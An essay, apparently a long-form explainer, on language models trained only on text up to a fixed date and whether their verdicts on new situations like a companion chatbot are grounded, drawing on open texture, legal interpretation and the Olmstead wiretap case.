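# Asking frozen language models to judge situations their training era never contained

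## Models whose reading stops at a fixed date

A frozen model is a language model whose training text ends at a chosen date and whose weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, stay fixed after training. If the date is 1930, the text covers telephones, divorce and the cinema but not chatbots. A user can still describe a chatbot in the vocabulary of 1930, ask whether a lonely man would be wise to befriend it, and get a fluent answer. Economists built several of these models to test forecasts, and historians want to use them to study the past. Another hope is that they could preserve a record of what people valued before AI began to influence their judgment. But a model produces an answer whether or not the old text contains anything relevant to the question.

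### How a language model learns

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. The idea predates computers. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov analysed the letter sequences in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, and between 1948 and 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used counts of short sequences to measure how predictable written English is. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), a set of teaching materials, explains that current models take the same approach on a far larger scale, using statistics that are learned instead of compiled by hand.

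Training starts with software that cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that does follow, then shifts each weight slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats the step billions of times. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, write the quantity that the program drives down as

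$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual token *y* at position *t*, given everything before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

The formula has no term for truth or for right and wrong. A model learns attitudes the same way it learns spelling. If the novels and advice columns of a period usually blame the man after a broken engagement, blame becomes the probable continuation. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans similarly argues that this kind of training teaches a model to imitate text, and that saying true things is a different goal which needs its own examples.

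The cutoff is the date after which a model's builders intend to exclude all text from its training, but builders date text in different ways. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) set the cutoff for talkie-1930, an English model, at 31 December 1930 because the US public domain ends there. Liu (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026) included any Chinese text written before 1840, regardless of when it was first printed. Yan, Tang and colleagues (*DatedGPT*, 2026) sort web pages by the year a crawler fetched them, so a page in their 2015 set may have been written in the 1990s.

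Each of these rules sets a latest date for the training text, but none sets an earliest date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was built from English sources that begin in 1700 and date mostly from 1800 to 1900, so its "1913" answers largely reflect the nineteenth century. Liu's corpus goes back more than two thousand years, and the training repeated its oldest texts up to two and a half times.

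A current chatbot that plays a person from 1930 has no cutoff in this sense. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) distinguishes a limit set by training from one the model acts out, and only a limit set by training keeps later knowledge out of the weights. A modern model trained further on old books has no such cutoff either, because it was first trained on a much larger amount of modern text.

The training described so far produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the question "Is it wrong to confide in a machine?", a base model may well add three more questions, because questions in printed books often come in a series. To get a verdict, a researcher has to write a passage that would naturally end in a judgment, or supply several endings and check which one the model assigns the highest probability. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025)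 uses the second method on a test of everyday common sense, in which the model picks the most likely of four endings to a short scene.

Post-training is the later stage that makes a model answer questions. The builders train the base model on pairs of instructions and good responses, and often then reward the answers that a judge prefers. This stage is also a second way for present-day ideas to influence the model, because a 2026 model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded talkie's answers.

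### The frozen models that exist

In a talk, Evans proposed "vintage" models, trained from scratch on text up to a chosen date, such as 2019 or 200 AD. Researchers could use a model that stops in 2019 to test forecasting methods on the pandemic, or one that stops in 1989 to test whether a machine can reinvent the web. Evans also mentioned the appeal of talking with someone from 1700. The talk does not mention having the models judge moral cases that did not arise in their period. That use came later and requires more of the models than their builders promised.

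Evans expected the obstacles to be finding enough text and money, and thought a model might need 50 trillion words. Developers have so far managed to train models on far fewer.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Levine and colleagues |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | Luo and colleagues |
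| Ranke-4B | several, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Luo and colleagues |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | Liu |
| ChronoGPT | yearly, 1999 to 2024 | 1.5 billion | 7 billion tokens to 1999, 65 billion more to 2024 | He and colleagues |
| DatedGPT | yearly, 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion tokens for each model | Yan and colleagues |

Parameters are a model's adjustable weights, and their number is a rough measure of its capacity. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, comes in five versions with different cutoffs. The yearly families come from finance, where testing a model's predictions is worthless if its training data already includes the next year's news. The most heavily trained are those in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which have up to 4 billion parameters and were trained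 on a trillion tokens in date order. The court chronicles that dominate Lüshi-1840's later material stop in 1820, and Liu estimates that its coverage ends closer to that year than to the 1840 in its name.

More small models are appearing. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and several hobbyists have trained models on Victorian text. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, describes a 340-million-parameter model with a 1900 cutoff that cost about $80. Lüshi-1840 took 21 hours to train on a single processor. Low cost matters because testing whether a verdict depends on chance requires training the same model more than once, which is affordable at these sizes.

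There has been less progress on larger models. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues wrote that they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 system, and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In September *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as among the largest models of its kind, and there was no sign of a bigger one in early December.

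These models are weak by current standards. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Luo and colleagues measured 55.8 percent for talkie's base model and 43.3 percent for TypewriterLM. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019 with about an eighth of talkie's parameters, got 50.8 percent, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 77.4. Part of the gap is unfair to the old models, because the test includes questions about things discovered after their cutoff. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on modern web text. When they removed the anachronistic questions, the twin's lead on tests of knowledge fell by roughly half. The builders suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. Such a twin will also matter for moral verdicts, because it helps separate the effect of the old text from what any model of that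 size would do.

### Three senses of "pre-AI"

People who want a pre-AI source can mean three different dates, and the choice changes what they get.

The earliest cutoff predates computers. A model with a 1930 cutoff has seen no text about digital machines, so it cannot answer a question about a chatbot with a stock phrase about chatbots. A surprising amount of text is available from before that date, but all of it has to be transcribed from paper, and the transcription is bad. In the talkie team's experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70 percent. The bigger problem is the distance from present life. Marriage, work, religion and medicine have changed over nearly a century, and all of these differences can affect the model's verdict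 on a chatbot even though AI didn't cause them.

A later cutoff falls before deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that came to dominate the field after a striking win in an image-recognition contest in 2012. The ChronoGPT models from 1999 to 2011 meet this cutoff, but DatedGPT begins just too late. Life in 2005 already included email, mobile phones and online dating, so a question about a digital companion would be much closer to everyday experience. However, the text from this period already discusses thinking machines, both in decades of science fiction and in writing about ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist and in which some users confided. The text is also scarce. ChronoGPT's builders assembled 7 billion tokens of openly available text from before 2000, compared with talkie's 260 billion from before 1931, probably in part because copyright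 covers so much of what people published in the decades between. Evans points out that for 1990 there is little of the casual talk that later filled Reddit and other social media, and thinks this may not matter for forecasting or invention. It probably does matter for values, because casual talk is where ordinary people argue about their friends and marriages in their own words.

The latest cutoff considered here is the arrival of chatbots in daily life, which dates from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Text up to 2021 is plentiful, and the world it describes is very like the present one. If a model trained on it gives a different verdict from people now, few large changes other than AI could explain the difference. This cutoff does worst on purity, because by 2021 the web held years of argument about AI ethics, companion apps already had devoted users, and language models had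 written some of the pages. In families with one model per year, the 2022 model may include text from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the 2021 model is safer. Older models that weren't designed for this purpose also count as frozen by the definition used here, such as GPT-2 XL, which has not changed since 2019.

A later cutoff therefore makes the training text more useful for answering a question about AI, but also makes it harder to rule out that the answer merely repeats what people were already saying about AI.

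### Why anyone wants an unexposed judge

Companies use human judgment to train AI systems. People write the rules and choose which answers are better. More and more of these people use AI every day. Suppose this has changed them, so that they now see a chatbot's constant agreement as ordinary good manners. Their ratings would then reinforce a standard they had picked up from AI. Asking them to reflect would not help, because they would be judging by the changed standard. Comparing them with people who have never been exposed to AI would show the change, but such people are getting hard to find.

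Old opinion polls are a partial substitute, but they record answers only to the questions pollsters asked at the time, and no pollster in 1995 asked whether a widow should tell her troubles to a language model. Old books have the same gap, and anyone who uses them to infer what their authors would have said does so from a present-day perspective. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes this difficulty in historical research. A historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot set aside knowledge of the Second World War, and no prompt fully removes that knowledge from a modern language model. Göttlich et al. hope that models with a real cutoff will let researchers measure past attitudes rigorously.

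This work is about the study of history. Using frozen models to check the people who supervise AI extends the argument, and it depends on a premise about those people that is plausible but needs its own evidence. The idea is still appealing because a frozen model is the only source from before a change that can be asked a question nobody had thought of until afterward.

A frozen model can answer a question about something after its cutoff without having any basis for the answer. He and colleagues gave their dated models a list of American presidents and asked them to complete it with the final name. For the winner of the 2020 election, the versions with cutoffs from 2010 to 2013 produced "Bill Gates". The wording doesn't show that the answer is baseless. Readers can tell it is wrong because the record shows that Joe Biden won. A moral verdict on a new case is worded just as confidently, but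 there is no record to check it against.

A 1930 model might return "no" when asked whether a widower's children should object to his spending his evenings talking to a machine that replies like an old friend. This verdict is grounded if it depends on what the texts of the era valued and not on irrelevant details. It would have to change if the training texts had expressed a different view of friendship, grief or the duties of children, and stay the same if the question were reworded without changing its meaning. The verdict is arbitrary if it would change for reasons unrelated to the era's values, such as an equivalent wording or a different random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order in which it is trained on its texts. Stability alone does not make a verdict grounded, because a model that returned "there is no harm in it" to every question would pass any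 test of rewording without drawing on anything from 1930.

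## What makes a situation new to an old model

A situation is new to a model when its morally relevant features, or the combination of them, do not occur in the model's training text. The same case can therefore be new to one model and familiar to another. A companion app is new to talkie-1930, but not to a model trained on web text from 2021, which includes users' reviews of such apps. Novelty comes in degrees, and the more novel a situation is, the less likely the model's answer is to be grounded. A 1930 model's verdict on a talking machine, for example, can be grounded only if its training text covers some of what matters about such a machine.

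### Four grades of novelty

The mildest case is a new instance of an old kind. A swindler has a language model write a letter in the style of a man's daughter, asking him for money. People writing before 1931 discussed forged letters at length in statutes, trial reports, sermons and novels, and they objected to posing as someone else to take money. That objection applies whether the swindler uses a pen or software. If a 1930 model condemns the letter, it repeats a judgment that people of the time had already made.

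Sometimes the old concepts still fit, but a new fact changes the judgment. In 1930 a man who recognised his daughter's voice on the telephone had good reason to believe he was talking to her. Software can now imitate a voice from a short recording, so sending money because of a phone call alone has become careless. The old value, that a prudent man knows whom he is paying, has not changed. The model lacks one fact, which a questioner can supply in a sentence. That sentence may still have little effect on a model trained on thousands of pages that treat a familiar voice as proof.

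Harder cases arise when a technology separates things that had always come together. Someone who kept you company in 1930 could hear you, answer you, remember last week's troubles and feel something about them. A chatbot does the first three and perhaps not the last. In 1930, a dog could feel but not converse, and a gramophone could play speech but not hear. Nothing could hold a full conversation without feeling anything, so writers who praised company had no reason to specify which part they were praising.

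The most extreme cases are those for which the era had no concept. Suppose a company runs ten thousand copies of one program, each in a different conversation all day, and deletes all but one in the evening. If the copies have minds, has anyone died? People developed words like "death" and "murder" for creatures with one body and one life. Some of the old text is still relevant. In the 1690s John Locke asked whether a prince whose consciousness moved into a cobbler's body would still be the prince. In 1775 Thomas Reid asked whether two or three beings made from the material of his brain would all be him. Reid meant the question as an objection to materialism, though, and did not ask what anyone would owe the copies.

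### The widower's machine

A widower talks every day with a machine that says it is fond of him. He knows it is a machine. He pays a company a monthly fee for it, and the company earns more the longer he stays. The machine never contradicts him, and the talks cheer him up. Most people assume it feels nothing, though nobody has proved this. Has he been wronged? Being worse off would not be enough, because someone must have treated him badly.

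This case falls mainly in the third grade, company without a companion who feels. Describing it to a 1930 model in present-day words does not work, because some of those words had other meanings then. When one user asked talkie about the computers of the future, it described them working in offices, with a comfortable income and hours "from ten to six". In 1930 a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. When the user specified digital computers, talkie described people who calculate "by means of the fingers alone". Luo and colleagues found similar slips when they asked TypewriterLM, the model with a 1913 cutoff, to define nine words whose use changed with industrialisation. It gave the railway sense of "train", but defined "coach" as a horse-drawn carriage and "matches" as the act of matching, without mentioning lighting fires. They tried one prompt per word and call the results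 preliminary, but the hazard is clear. A reader in 1930 would take a "program" for a concert sheet and a "model" for someone who poses for painters.

Questions about the future in plain words also produce odd answers. In one answer reproduced in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicted that in 2026 steamships would connect London and New York in ten days. The liner *Bremen* had crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929, so this forecast was out of date before the model's cutoff. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* offers a likely explanation. The historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 instances of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. A question about the distant future produced an answer about Heaven and "the end of all things terrestrial". Although some details of the Second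 World War had leaked into its training text, talkie answered no when asked about the chance of a second world war, then listed places where one might start.

Talkie describes even itself as a person rather than a machine that talks. In the forum post *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, it says it is an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856, who studied law but never practised. The prompt invited a human answer, but the old text Talkie learned from also favors one, because nearly every "I" in it belongs to a person or a character.

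A questioner therefore has to write a restatement, a description of the case in words that the era had. Here are three.

- "A widower keeps in his parlour an amusing automaton, which answers when he speaks and declares that it is fond of him. Has he been wronged?"
- "A widower pays a companion to sit with him every day. She flatters him, and professes a fondness that she does not feel. Has he been wronged?"
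- "A widower receives a letter every day from a lady who declares that she is fond of him. The lady is an impostor, and a business house composes the letters. Has he been wronged?"

The word "automaton" belongs with writing about toys, clockwork exhibits and the hobbies of old men. A man who owns a toy can hardly be its victim, and a writer of the period would probably have called him childish at worst. This wording keeps the fact that he knows what he is talking to, but it leaves out the company and how good the conversation is.

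Describing a paid companion connects the question to an old literature on flattery, from Plutarch's essay on telling a flatterer from a friend to novels in which a hired companion courts an old man for his legacy. Most of that writing would support the answer that she has wronged him, but some would not, because companionship was respectable work for women without an income, and an agreeable manner was part of the job. This wording keeps the payment and the constant agreement, but it adds a woman who knows her own feelings and chooses to lie about them.

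Describing the letters as an impostor's makes them a matter for the police. Old text on this subject, including the law of false pretences and newspaper warnings about matrimonial advertisements, leaves little doubt that the widower is a victim. Post-training may push Talkie further toward that judgment, because Levine and colleagues used letter-writing and etiquette manuals, which contain firm views on sincerity. The wording keeps the business and the absence of anyone who is fond of him, but it makes him ignorant of the truth, whereas the real widower knows it.

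These verdicts are predictions from the old literature and still need testing on a model. If they are right, the same man gets "no", "probably" and "certainly" from a single body of values, depending on what the questioner compares the machine to. Tests that reword a question without changing its meaning would not catch this, because these three wordings mean different things. Other comparisons are possible, and a questioner who compared the machine to a devoted dog would probably get warm approval.

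A prompt's wording can also change which period the answer reflects. Breen found that capitalizing "Discoveries" in a prompt led talkie to write verse like Tennyson's, while more modern phrasing produced something closer to the 1920s. Using "robot" instead of "automaton" might have a similar effect, since "robot" entered English only in the early 1920s.

### Can a neutral wording help?

*Time Machine Experiments* describes a careful attempt to restate old opinion-poll questions fairly for talkie. The team chose 12 items from roughly 420 wordings and turned each into an unfinished sentence followed by "because", so that the model had to supply both a judgment and a reason. They kept moral vocabulary out of the part they wrote. A 1936 question about "the birth control movement", for example, became "For married couples to use means to limit the number of their children is". When a question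 depended on something that happened after 1930, they looked for an older practice behind it. A 1954 question about a Supreme Court decision became one about teaching children of different races in the same schools. They dropped the questions they could not restate.

All three versions of the widower's case break the rule on moral vocabulary, with "amusing", "flatters" and "impostor". A version that follows the rule might read: "For a widower to talk every day with a machine that tells him it is fond of him is". This is better, but the difficulty remains because the old text contains its own explanations for a machine that talks. One is recorded speech, although a recording cannot answer questions. *Voice Synthesis, Simulation, and Mediation in Victorian Poetry* (Bartlett, 2024) places the origins of synthetic voices in the nineteenth century, alongside the phonograph and the telephone, so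 a voice from a box was familiar by 1930.

The other explanation is a hidden person. In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court in Vienna a chess-playing automaton known as the Turk, which later toured Europe and America with a human player concealed inside. Philosophy also gave readers reason to suspect a trick. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recalls Descartes's argument that a machine might produce particular utterances but could not arrange words appropriately across all the circumstances of life, and notes that machines generally failed at such conversation until recently, so the argument faced few counterexamples. In most pre-1931 text, then, a machine that converses well is probably a trick, and even the neutral wording comes to suggest an impostor. The questioner could add that there is no recording and nobody hidden, but a voice that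 speaks to a bereaved man under those conditions sounds like a séance, and the 1920s produced a large literature on mediums.

The rule about dropping questions makes sense for opinion polls, but it would remove most questions about minds that can be copied and deleted, because there is no older practice to put in their place.

A questioner could instead explain the new thing in full. Levine and colleagues tested this with computer programs, which did not exist in 1930. They showed vintage models some example Python functions, then gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of new problems. The models solved a few, always with a one-line program or a small change to an example, such as swapping a plus for a minus to turn an encoder into a decoder. This is some evidence that an old model can use a concept from outside its era when the prompt supplies it, though working out what the makers of a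 man's only confidant owe him is a much bigger step than adapting an example program.

### Open texture

The restatements diverge because nobody who used the words "companion" and "fraud" before 1931 had such a machine in mind. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this condition in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, lists Waismann's examples, including a gigantic cat, a disappearing friend and radioactive gold. Suppose the animal next door looks and purrs like a cat, then grows enormous or comes back to life after dying. People who have used the word all their lives would hesitate to call it a cat. A dictionary would not help them, because its writers did not foresee such a case.

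Waismann called this feature of words open texture, which he described as something like the *possibility* of vagueness. "Heap" is already vague, because speakers today disagree about whether some piles of sand are heaps. With "gold", people may be able to classify every sample tested so far and still be unsure about one that gives off an unknown radiation. "Companion" was like "gold" in this respect. People in 1930 could say who was and was not a companion, but knowing that doesn't help decide whether the machine is one.

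*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had read, and objects that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The widower's case raises both kinds of question. Evidence might one day show whether the machine feels anything, but no discovery about the machine would settle whether a thing that feels nothing can be company, because that depends partly on what "company" means. A restatement of the case has to take a position on both questions, since "automaton" suggests that the machine feels nothing and "companion" suggests that it is company.

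The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart raised this problem in law with an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car may not be. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart used the example in a 1958 debate to argue that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* points out that Hart rejected the view of some legal realists that the uncertain cases show laws are not really rules. His reply also applies to frozen models, because uncertainty about the widower's machine is no reason to doubt a judgment about the forged letter.

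Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, denied that the wording of a rule could settle even the clear cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles was meant to cover it. A judge has to ask what the rule is for to decide whether it applies.

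This partly helps with the widower. If writers before 1931 condemned flatterers because flattery gives a man a false idea of himself, their objection also applies to a machine that never contradicts him, since it can mislead him as well as any courtier. If they instead condemned flatterers for getting money by lying about their feelings, the objection depends on whether a company lies when its product professes a fondness that the customer doesn't believe in. Old text that gives reasons is therefore more useful than text that only condemns, and having a model complete a "because" at least shows which reason its answer resembles.

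Hart's later work explains why a rule's purpose can also fail to settle a case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argues that lawmakers have to write for classes of people, acts and things because they cannot give each person separate directions. They also cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete. The people who banned vehicles wanted quiet in the park and were thinking of cars. They had never considered whether quiet should give way to a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so they had no view for a judge to uncover. When a toy car does appear, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite.

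A judge who makes this choice holds an office and answers for the reasons given. When a frozen model returns a verdict on the widower, nobody in 1930 has made that choice. The model returns the verdict because one continuation was more probable than another.

### When technology splits a concept

Waismann's cat and the toy car in the park are isolated cases, but technology can make unforeseen cases so common that a whole society has to deal with them. The usual example is the mechanical ventilator. Until the mid-twentieth century, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped at nearly the same time, so doctors did not need to know which mattered most. Ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed treating such patients as dead.

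A 1930 model would very probably classify a warm patient with a heartbeat as alive. That answer would be faithful to the training text but almost useless to the committee, because the writers of that text had no reason to choose between the heart and the brain when defining death. The ventilator made that choice necessary, and the widower's machine requires a similar choice about what counts as company.

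Philosophers of technology, among them Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr, call this conceptual disruption and distinguish several forms of it. In one form, a gap, people have no concept for the new thing, such as a mind that exists in ten thousand copies. In another, two concepts both apply but imply different conduct. The widower's machine is an appliance, which he may switch off and forget, but it is also something like a friend, whom it would be unkind to drop. In a third form, which they call misalignment, an old concept still applies but no longer serves the values people used it to protect, as when "consent" covers a click on terms nobody has read.

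Some inventions don't cause this kind of trouble. Within a lifetime of the telephone's arrival, people were calling a talk on it a conversation, apparently without much hesitation. Old text contains many similar adjustments, to the telegraph, the phonograph and the radio. They are some of the best evidence of how people of the time extended their concepts, and a 1930 model has learned from text written before and after each change.

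### Artificial beings before 1931

The old text describes artificial beings, though not chatbots, so the assumption that the situation is missing from it is only partly true. The New Republic's *How to Teach a Robot to Flirt* begins with the moving dolls that Hero of Alexandria designed in the first century and goes on to a thirteenth-century legend that the bishop Albertus Magnus had built an android. By 1930 the literature on artificial beings was substantial, and some of it comes close to the widower's situation.

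In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student makes a living creature and abandons it in disgust. The creature is eloquent and desperately lonely, and begs him for a mate. The novel is a rich source for thinking about what a maker owes his creation, but less helpful for thinking about what he owes a customer.

Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, predicts that machines will evolve until people are to them what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thought people would probably be better off that way, but he still called for war against the machines. He was objecting to comfortable dependence 159 years before ChatGPT. But he was at least half joking, and a model that learns only which words follow which may repeat his call for war as if it were entirely serious.

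Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", appeared in 1920 and in English soon afterwards. It falls after TypewriterLM's cutoff but before talkie's. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers by the thousand and grinds up the faulty ones, which anticipates part of the puzzle about copying and deleting minds. The workers then revolt and wipe out humanity.

The nearest match, E.T.A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), is older than any of these. A student named Nathanael falls in love with Olympia, who sits for hours while he reads her his poems. She never yawns or looks out of the window, and she says little except "Ah, ah!" He decides that nobody has ever understood him so well. Olympia is a clockwork doll, and the discovery drives him mad. Hoffmann adds that lawyers considered passing her off as human in society a fraud on the public, and that some men afterwards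 made their sweethearts sing a little out of time to prove that they were human.

So a reader in 1816 could already think about a tireless listener and a lonely man who mistakes attention for understanding. The lawyers in the story even offer a verdict, but it rests on concealment, and the widower knows he is talking to a machine. Olympia also barely speaks. None of these works describes someone conversing fluently with a known machine that a company sells to him. The widower's case is therefore still new by the definition used here, although several of its parts are old.

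Such fiction is useful because its writers deliberately did what a questioner now asks of the model. They imagined a being that did not exist and worked out what people should think of it. A verdict that draws on Hoffmann's worry about the perfect listener is therefore connected to the period and not an accident of wording, though it may reflect the opinion of one unusual writer.

The same stories can also mislead a model. They are a tiny part of the training text. One copy of *Frankenstein* is perhaps 100,000 tokens, about one part in 2.6 million of what talkie learned from. But they are a large share of the text in which an artificial being talks, so a question about such a being may draw on them disproportionately. The dangers they describe are mostly murder and rebellion, which help little in judging a machine whose main fault is that it agrees too much. Shelley's creature plainly has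 feelings, and Čapek's robots acquire them, so a model that follows either author takes a side on whether the real machine has feelings, which is the hardest question to answer about it.

A base model that continues the widower's story may also give it the ending that the genre requires. The Star's *Tales of 19th-century AI* (2024) compares Olympia with the mechanical doll in *Coppélia*, an 1870 ballet that adapts the same material. In the ballet, a young man flirts with a doll in a window, and Swanilda, the village girl who loves him, takes the doll's place. Nathanael throws himself from a tower, while the young man in the ballet gets married. A gloomy opening sentence in the question could move a model closer to an ending like Nathanael's, and a cheerful one closer to the ballet's, even if nothing else about the widower changed.

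## Three meanings of applying earlier values to a new case

"What would the people of 1930 have thought?" can mean three different things. It can mean their first reaction, which is what they would have said on hearing of the case without preparation. It can mean an implication of their principles, which may follow from what they wrote and defended even if none of them would have noticed it. Or it can mean their considered verdict, which is the conclusion they would have reached after learning how the new thing works and taking time to think it over. Someone who puts the widower's case to a frozen model gets one answer, and its wording doesn't show which of the three it is.

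### A baby in a glass dish

In vitro fertilisation shows how much the three meanings can differ. Suppose someone had told a newspaper reader in 1930 that doctors would one day take an egg from a wife who could not conceive, fertilise it with her husband's sperm in a glass dish and place the embryo in her womb. The reader would probably have reacted first with horror. Making a person in a dish belonged in stories about mad scientists, and many readers would have called it unnatural or an offence against God.

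Yet the principles that most of these readers professed favored the procedure. They thought marriage was for raising children, pitied couples who had none, and admired doctors who cured infirmities. The child would be the couple's own, and nobody would have committed adultery. A minister who preached against fertilization in a dish might have had to concede that his own sermons on motherhood supported it. Catholic readers' principles did agree with their horror, because Rome had ruled against artificial insemination in 1897.

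A considered verdict would have to account for facts that nobody had in 1930. Louise Brown, the first child conceived through in vitro fertilization, was born healthy in England in 1978, and millions have followed. Knowing that would probably remove much of the horror. But the reader would also learn that clinics often make more embryos than they use, and freeze or discard the rest. A person with firm views on unborn life might then approve of the treatment but insist that doctors make only one embryo at a time. That verdict differs from both the first reaction and what the sermons on motherhood imply.

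### What a text means and what people expected of it

American constitutional law is the best developed practice of applying old commitments to new things. Its judges regularly apply an eighteenth-century text to inventions that did not exist when it was written, and they publish their reasons, including their dissents.

*Abortion and original meaning* (Balkin, 2007) distinguishes the original meaning of a constitutional text from its original expected application. The original meaning is what the words conveyed when the text became law. The expected application is how people at the time thought the words would apply in practice. For example, the Eighth Amendment, adopted in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", but nobody then expected it to end hanging. Balkin argues that judges should be faithful to the words and the principles behind them, and that each generation has to decide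 for itself which punishments are cruel. Justice Antonin Scalia wanted judges to apply the principle as people in 1791 would have applied it. He argued that otherwise the clause would give no protection against a later, more brutal generation.

Scalia's worry is very close to the reason for wanting a frozen model, because under Balkin's method a present-day reader always applies the earlier values, and AI may have changed that reader's standards. Expected applications avoid this problem, but they exist only for cases people had already thought about.

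In *Original Expected Applications Redux*, the legal scholar Solum (2023) distinguishes what a text communicates, what it applies to, and what people believe it applies to. In 1791 the word "arms" would have brought to mind muskets, swords and flintlock pistols. If it meant a weapon that one person can carry, it covered revolvers once they were invented, although nobody in 1791 had any beliefs about them. Solum treats people's beliefs about what a text applies to as strong evidence of what its words meant. The evidence is not conclusive, because people misjudge the consequences of their own rules and because facts change.

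A change in the facts can reverse the right answer while the meaning of a rule stays the same. Solum cites research by John Stinneford, who concludes that "unusual" in 1791 meant contrary to long usage. The pillory may have been cruel then, but it was common, so the clause allowed it. Pillories have since fallen out of use, so the clause now forbids them, even though its meaning hasn't changed. If a model trained on text from 1791 approved of the pillory, its answer would match people's opinion at the time but not what their rule requires today.

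The philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction in a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books about Richard Nixon's promise to appoint "strict constructionists" to the Supreme Court. Dworkin imagined a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he would not accept that his instruction covers only those. If a child persuaded him that he was wrong about one of them, he would say that the instruction still stood and that he had misapplied it. In Dworkin's terms, the father gave his children the concept of fairness rather than his conception of it, which is his own theory of what is fair.

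Dworkin read the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel punishments as an appeal to the concept of cruelty, not to the conception of it that people held in 1791. He thought later readers were still bound by what the word meant then. If historians discovered that "cruel" had meant "expensive" in 1791, he thought the amendment would ban expensive punishments.

Applying a concept is difficult because it takes moral judgment. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* illustrates this with the guarantee of "equal protection of the laws". The people who wrote the guarantee did not mean to ban discrimination by sex. On Dworkin's view, judges have to ask whether such discrimination in fact denies people equal protection, and they cannot answer that question from history.

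Solum objects that readers who argue this way often get the concept wrong because they rely on what the words suggest to them now. For example, Solum and Max Crema argue that "due process" in the Fifth Amendment had a narrow technical sense, close to what lawyers mean by serving process on a defendant, whereas modern readers take it to promise fair procedures. The same mistake is easy to make with text from 1930. A questioner who derives a rule about chatbots from an essay praising "sincerity" may be using the modern sense of the word.

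### Wiretapping in 1928

The Fourth Amendment, also from 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether that covered a telephone call. Roy Olmstead ran an illegal liquor business in Seattle during Prohibition. Federal agents tapped the telephone lines in the basement of a large office building and in the streets near the conspirators' homes, without trespassing on anyone's property, and listened for nearly five months.

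Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the majority, began with the wording. The amendment lists material things, and the agents had only listened, without taking anything or entering anywhere. Taft accepted that the amendment protected a sealed letter in the post, but he reasoned that a letter is a paper and that the government had taken charge of it by giving itself a monopoly on carrying mail. He argued that a man who installs a telephone intends to send his voice out of his house, and that the wires beyond it are no more part of his home than the highways they run along. He added that Congress could pass a law if it wanted to protect telephone calls.

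Justice Louis Brandeis, who dissented, began with the framers' purpose. In 1791 a government could get at a man's secrets only by force, such as torture or breaking into his house, so the framers wrote against force. But they wanted to protect the privacy of his life, which a wiretap could now invade without anyone entering his house. Brandeis saw no essential difference between a sealed letter and a private phone call. He thought a wiretap was, if anything, worse than opening a letter, because it exposed everyone the man called and everyone who called him. He added that a court that looked only at the words would not have protected mailed letters either. He also expected inventions that would let a government reproduce papers in court without removing them from a drawer.

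Justice Pierce Butler agreed with Brandeis about the result but thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to reach it. He reasoned that callers paid for the private use of the line, and that agents who listened in to find evidence were literally searching for it.

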